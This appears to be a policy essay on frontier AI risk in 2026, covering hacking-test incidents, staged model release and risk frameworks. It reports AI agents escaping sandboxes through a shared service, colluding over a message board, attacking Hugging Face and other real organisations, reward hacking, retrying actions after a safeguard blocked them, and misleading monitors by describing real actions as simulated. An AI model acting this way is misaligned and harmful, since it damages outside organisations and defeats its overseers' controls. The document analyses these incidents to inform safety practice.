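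Outsiders are harder for an executive to control, but they often depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, can demand an outside review of the reports, but it had not done so for the August one.

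Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has a monopoly on the systems' capabilities. This conflicts with the lesson of the human-feedback gap, since each additional person with unfiltered access might misuse it. A developer can reduce the conflict by sharing a model's general abilities while leaving the biology classifiers on. An outside group that wants to check an executive's power needs a model as good at research and strategy as the executive's, but it rarely needs instructions for making a virus. Hacking ability is harder to withhold, because outsiders may need it to defend themselves against the executive's model.

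## What happens when developers run AI agents with safeguards reduced?

An AI agent can do serious harm without anyone at the company wanting it to, as METR's 2025 essay warned. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had targeted real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards in every case.

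### Why testers switch safeguards off

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their hacking tests without classifiers, which would hide much of what a model can do. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and found that agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked. Testing a model's full capabilities therefore also gives it more chances to misbehave.

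Agents run with reduced safeguards come close to unmitigated capability but don't quite reach it. The models in OpenAI's breach and in Anthropic's first three incidents were not helpful-only versions, so they could still refuse. The sandbox was the main barrier between them and outsiders. If it failed, outsiders would face roughly the ability that the testers were trying to measure.

### The breach of Hugging Face

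ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved in the attack that followed ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

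Both models ran without classifiers. They also lacked the instructions to stay within bounds and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents all fetched software from one shared service, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used it to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

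Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud service, and used a leaked login to store files at a third company. Hugging Face had to cut off access and replace stolen credentials. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected and that none of the agents' changes reached Hugging Face's released software.

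One Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task by calculating the flags without doing the hacking. But they believed that the scorer would read their logs and reject any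 flag obtained in the wrong way, so they went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer.

OpenAI had never set up that check. As METR understands it, the agents could have handed in the calculated flags and passed.

The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined anyway, partly to help the others.

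The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's break-ins

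OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for released models were off, although the models still had their safety training.

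- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. It took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get into the company's database.
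- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic said that the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

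In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because its own prompts had told Claude that there was no internet access. It withdrew that judgement in September. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When researchers replayed the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

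### The UK institute's tests

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of these attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

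*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real-world harm. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended the tests. Out-Law reports that the institute listed five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

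Agents misbehaved in about one in 12 of AISI's attempts, compared with one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first search. AISI gave its agents an open connection, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working route to the internet. The tasks and models differed too, so the gap doesn't mean that AISI's agents were 2,000 times as dangerous. But it suggests that the same kind of test can be far riskier in one set-up than in another.

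AISI has also tested this behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the hacking classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, although nobody had asked for the attack and the targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

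A simulation lets testers repeat the same situation many times and compare models fairly. These two percentages still mix willingness with skill, because an agent has to attempt an attack and also succeed. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, the results would almost exactly match AISI's figures, and Astra would be the better hacker. Two equally skilled models would also produce those figures if Astra were between four and five times as willing to try, which would make it less trustworthy.

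Models may also behave differently when they suspect that a situation is fake. In Anthropic's simulations, its newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A simulation could therefore exaggerate the harm a model would do to real people, or understate it if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

### How much was ability, and how much was everything else?

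Ability clearly matters inside a developer. OpenAI's agents got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about, and a weaker model would probably have stayed in its sandbox however badly it wanted to cheat. But ability was only part of the cause, as a simple calculation shows:

expected escapes = n × t × b

The expected number of escapes is n × t × b, where n is the number of runs, t is the chance that an agent tries to go beyond its task, and b is the chance that it gets out if it tries. In an invented example, if a developer does 20,000 runs, one agent in 1,000 tries, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, the expected number is 0.2. If somebody leaves the internet open by mistake and b rises to 1, the expected number rises to 20, although the model is no more capable. If the model were ten times less likely to try, the expected number after the same mistake would be two.

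Anthropic's incidents were like the second case. Its models didn't have to break out, and they got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Many older models could probably have done that. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

At OpenAI, ability mattered more because it raised b. In the earlier formula for total risk, s is the share of harm that a channel's safeguards prevent. For internal use, s depends on the model as well as the sandbox. A more capable model is more likely to get out of the same sandbox and can do more damage once it is out, so s falls while U rises. A developer that keeps its old sandbox for a new model may therefore be increasing the risk much faster than the model's test scores suggest.

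The calculation also treats each run as separate, but OpenAI's runs weren't. Once a few agents had found a way out, they posted it on the message board for hundreds of others to use.

Anthropic's later experiments offer the best evidence about models' tendencies. Anthropic put several models into three simulated versions of the incidents. The first was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going beyond the permitted targets. The second was a set of ordinary programming jobs that a model couldn't finish without pushing at the limits of its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

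| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, trained to reward hack | – | – | 38% |

Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, but Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave its sandbox. Ranking the two by capability alone would have wrongly identified Mythos 5.1 as the riskier model.

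The bottom row shows the effect of training. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. The researchers had kept the necessary hacking simple so that they would be measuring willingness rather than skill.

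OpenAI's records fit this explanation. The company found that cheating became more common during the training that produced its research model, and that agents sometimes received rewards for it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and got full marks.

The exact percentages in Anthropic's table are not very reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such situations arise in practice. The large differences between models are more believable, though Anthropic is wary of reading much into the models' exact order.

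### Would the usual safeguards have made a difference?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a full rerun of its incidents with the same models and all the public safeguards on. Some narrower comparisons suggest the safeguards would have helped a great deal.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of as much as 100 or more when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of a public OpenAI product. The experiments did not include the classifiers, and they changed the instructions and software together, so the effect of each is unclear. Soon after the breach, OpenAI had also locked away the research model that did most of the hacking, so the comparison may not have included it.

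OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on some of the original records and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. METR didn't assess whether classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The hacking classifiers from three of Anthropic's models all flagged each record within its first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack, so Anthropic also had them score the models' actions alone. In each of the first three incidents, every classifier it tried flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, including many before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

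Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool that can block an agent's risky actions, did less well. It would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The researchers then let the models continue after a block. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get round the block and was blocked again. There were few of these trials, but they show how the same models responded to a safeguard that the original runs lacked.

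A single sentence was sometimes enough to stop Opus 4.7 from acting against the real company. When researchers replayed parts of its run unchanged, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firm note from the user cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real and was treating its own actions as permitted.

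Clear rules probably won't constrain every model. OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to use only the intended flaw, but they put enormous effort into getting around them.

But developers can't run these tests with all the public safeguards on, because classifiers that stop an agent from attacking Hugging Face will also stop it from doing the exercise.

### Isolation and monitoring as the answer

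The developers reply that internal tests need different safeguards, mainly strong isolation and close monitoring. Anthropic says testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. This position is sensible because a sealed environment protects outsiders without hiding what the model can do.

Since July, OpenAI has started running high-risk tests in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, and has removed the shared software service that the agents exploited. It is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every model with access to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

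Anthropic has built monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox as they happen, and says the monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. It has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to records and staff.

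Monitoring only helps if somebody acts on what it finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the shared service, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around then. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the agents overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The new 30-minute rule directly addresses this failure to act, as long as people follow it when stopping a test would be expensive.

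Monitors can also fail when a model's reasoning misleads them. One Anthropic monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic is working on making the monitor harder to mislead in this way.

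A more basic difficulty with isolation is that a developer has to build the sandbox before testing shows what the model can do. OpenAI designed its sandbox based on what it understood about the threat at the time, but its agents turned out to be better at hacking than it had expected. A cautious developer would have to design the sandbox for a model considerably more capable than it expects, and assume the model will try to escape.

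## Does releasing a model in stages answer the argument?

Developers can release a model in stages, giving only vetted users its most dangerous functions, at least at first. If this works, very few people ever reach the model's unmitigated capability, so measuring risk by that capability would greatly overestimate it.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the weights of a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. The delay gave researchers time to look for misuse, but OpenAI couldn't take back the weights it had published.

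Toby Shevlane's paper *Structured Access* (2022) proposed keeping the model on the developer's computers and letting people use it only through an interface that limits what they can do. Solaiman and colleagues draw a related distinction between releasing part of a system and giving particular people practical access to it. The 2026 programmes mostly combine the two ideas. Customers don't get the weights, and the developer decides which safeguards to relax, for whom and when.

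### Who gets what

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover use by both groups.

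In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

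A week later, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers covering hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave access to Glasswing members. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones, so that people who needed help with virus research wouldn't also get help with hacking.

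Anthropic replaced this small group with an application process in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
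| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for the two higher tiers must attest that they do background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network connections. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. It normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or police.

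OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak's Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking safeguards that surround the model, and its Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for more advanced work. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers and planned to give Daybreak Blue users access later. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

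Google has also started by giving models to small groups. Conger, a journalist, reported in July that Google had given a cybersecurity model to a few testing partners. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September, had restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

Some customers get the results of a model's work without being able to give it instructions. Since August, Anthropic has offered to scan its corporate customers' code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who scans somebody else's code,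 so customers may scan only code they own.

### Fewer people, and a way to cut them off

Staged release can add little risk even if the vetting is poor, because few people get the unguarded version. Suppose a developer has ten million users and gives the unguarded version to 200 organisations with 50 users each, which is 10,000 people, or 0.1% of the total. If they are no more trustworthy than anybody else, they add 0.001U to the risk in the earlier formula, where U is the harm if everybody had unguarded access. If the safeguards on the public version stop 99% of the harm, the public version adds 0.01U, ten times as much.

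This depends on the programme staying small. If it grew a hundredfold, a million people would have access, and they would add 0.1U unless the vetting worked. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. A programme that included them all would have to rely much more on checking who they are and watching what they do.

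Developers can also shut off a service after launching it. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

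Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objects that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested and endorsed the result.

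Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic could comply because it hadn't published the weights. But the shutdown also left people who used Mythos 5 for defence without it for 19 days, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The victim who couldn't get help

Tight restrictions can hurt defenders who aren't in the chosen group. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving the model real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on the commercial models the company tried first blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

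Because other models had blocked its requests, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that blocked the requests as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face didn't name them.

The attacking agents were running inside OpenAI without classifiers, so safeguards on public services delayed the victim's investigation but didn't slow the attack. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps any stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. They can follow this advice only if somebody publishes a capable enough model, which attackers can also download.

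A well-run access programme could reduce this problem. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers responding to break-ins, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a two-day decision could have come after most of the damage. Companies therefore need approval before an attack starts. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

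Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Starting with companies whose software is widely used makes sense, because one repair protects many people. But a small hospital or a volunteer programmer has much less chance of being heard than Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to sell, and Fortune says OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Its security arguments may still be right, but outsiders should want more evidence for them than the company's word.

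### How long is the head start?

A staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Conger quotes Richard Barnes, a security researcher who has worked with Mythos, comparing this to the arrival of fuzzers about a decade ago. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to make it fail. At first they made attacks much easier, but technology companies then used them to check their own systems and eventually prevented most of those attacks.

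The time defenders have depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for hacking tasks. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so by these estimates an equally capable open model would have been due between about 7 August and 7 November.

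Defenders who got access later had less time.

| Access began | Who got it | Time left with a four-month gap | Time left with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 June | About 150 more | 2 months | 5 months |
| 21 August | Corporate customers, for code scans only | None | 2½ months |
| 6 October | Applicants to the three new tiers | None | 1 month |

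Flaws also take time to fix once they are found. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. Patching and waiting together take about two months. The organisations that joined in June therefore had roughly a week to find flaws if they wanted the fixes installed within a four-month gap, or a little over three months if the gap was seven months.

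The 45 days are only a convention. Some programs update themselves almost immediately, while equipment in a factory or hospital may go unpatched for years. Attackers need only a model good enough to exploit the flaws that remain unpatched, not one that matches Mythos Preview in every respect.

The lower estimate looks too short for some skills. Kimi K3 came out more than three months after Mythos Preview and was still well behind the leading US models on ExploitBench. But by October, according to Moonshot's own unverified figures, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash was far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. These comparisons come from different tests, and neither shows exactly when an open model caught up with Mythos Preview, but they suggest that a defender shouldn't have counted on much more than half a year before one did.

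Anthropic's own forecast allowed more time. In June it expected many other AI companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Attackers could have such a model sooner, because they need only one without safeguards and don't have to wait for many companies to build one.

Staging may lengthen the gap slightly by making distillation harder, though rivals can still learn a good deal of programming from the public version.

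### Did defenders use the time?

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

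Mozilla's result is the most encouraging because it counts flaws that were fixed. It also shows why nobody can expect to fix every flaw. If one new model found ten times as many as its predecessor, the next may find more that this one missed, and attackers will eventually have that model too.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which reported an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%.

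In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier criticised the low number of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already responded to part of this criticism, saying that many of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for fixing them, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

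The 14% is therefore an early figure, and the final share was probably considerably higher. Outsiders had trouble following what happened next. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project, notes that Anthropic published its record of disclosed flaws on 22 May and didn't update it until the project was nearly five months old. That covers the whole period in which a four-month head start would have mattered.

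If maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as people find them, giving more people a better tool for finding flaws won't help much. It may make things worse for a while, because a published fix can show attackers where to look in systems that haven't installed it. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Money for repairs may help more than extra access. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

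Some of the fastest repairs also used a model that was already public. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, through a product that Anthropic sells, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. It is hard to say how many of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws a public model would have found with the same money and effort.

### What staging does for each channel

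Staging reduces exposure through the developer's service, but anyone can still try to get past the safeguards on the public version. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to get past its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request). AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short test.

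Vetted users create a smaller opening with fewer safeguards behind it. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance in a given year of letting an attacker use its access, through a dishonest employee or a stolen login. With N independent organisations, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − 0.999ᴺ

This is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The contractors who used Mythos Preview with a stolen key didn't need a careless partner. Still, the developer can close an account if it notices the misuse, and some partners are more careful than others. OpenAI says its partners keep control of the model when they work for customers, with logging and human oversight depending on the job.

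Staging does nothing to prevent theft. Anthropic had to store the weights of Mythos Preview whether 50 companies or none could use the model. It also offered partners the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so more data centres probably hold copies. A long restricted stage makes the weights more tempting to steal, because a thief would have something that hardly anyone else can use.

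A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but can't control access to them afterwards. Moonshot's timetable for Kimi K3.1 Pro gave defenders at most a few weeks to prepare between the announcement and the promised release of the weights.

Staged release mostly doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model either. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so no release schedule would have made a difference. A developer that holds a model back for longer may also use it privately for longer. The June 2026 order was unusual because it also restricted internal use, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models.

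The repairs that defenders make during a staged release are the one benefit that reaches every channel. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox and people install the update, that flaw is no longer available to a thief with stolen weights, a criminal with an open model or an agent that escapes from a test. In the formula, the repair lowers U. This is the best reason to give defenders a model first, and it lets staging reduce the harm from a theft even though it can't make the theft less likely.

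Staged release helps most where defenders can act within months. They can often fix software that quickly, but a head start of four to seven months is short for developing and distributing a vaccine, or for persuading every company that makes DNA to screen its orders. Restricting a model's biology functions would still keep many people from using them through the service, but it would do much less to prepare the world for when someone has the same abilities without restrictions.

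## Should a risk assessment report risk with safeguards or without them?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, its highest level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The rating described what Astra could do without safeguards, while most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Someone who reads only the rating will therefore overestimate what a criminal can get from the public service, but looking only at that service doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights.

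### What the companies count

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, scored each model from Low to Critical, both before and after mitigation. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. Better safeguards could therefore make a model that scored High before mitigation releasable without reducing its abilities. The score before mitigation still determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights.

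In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the paired scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified safeguards and security good enough for that level. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

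Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. In September 2025, Google extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research.

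Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Including storage made sense because a stored model can be stolen. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic sets thresholds on "capability or usage". Usage matters most for misaligned models, because such a model can do more damage if a company relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive systems.

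Anthropic's Risk Reports judge the risk left after mitigation, but they call some of it "absolute" risk, which can confuse readers. In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and marginal risk as what its own models add to the risk from other developers' models. Both include the effect of safeguards, so a low absolute risk doesn't mean the model would be harmless without them.

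### Astra before it had any customers

OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that use those flaws without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

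Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The public couldn't yet use Astra, so an assessment of the public service would have found no risk from it. The capability threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act while the danger came from theft and its own use of the model.

By the time of the release, safeguards on the service also mattered, but the rating would have been the same however good they were. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the breach of Hugging Face, so the 2025 wording may not last.

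### Mythos 5, just below the line

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but places the model below CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could speed up an expert team and materially improve its chances of success, but that alone would not cross the threshold. It judges the model too weak at original ideas, and at recovering from serious mistakes, to replace most such specialists.

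Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card, to match the threat more closely, according to its record of policy changes. In February, it had summarised its case for Claude Opus 4.6 by saying that the model couldn't yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, and couldn't help novices enough either. This summary wasn't the formal threshold, but Mythos 5 would apparently have failed the first part of it.

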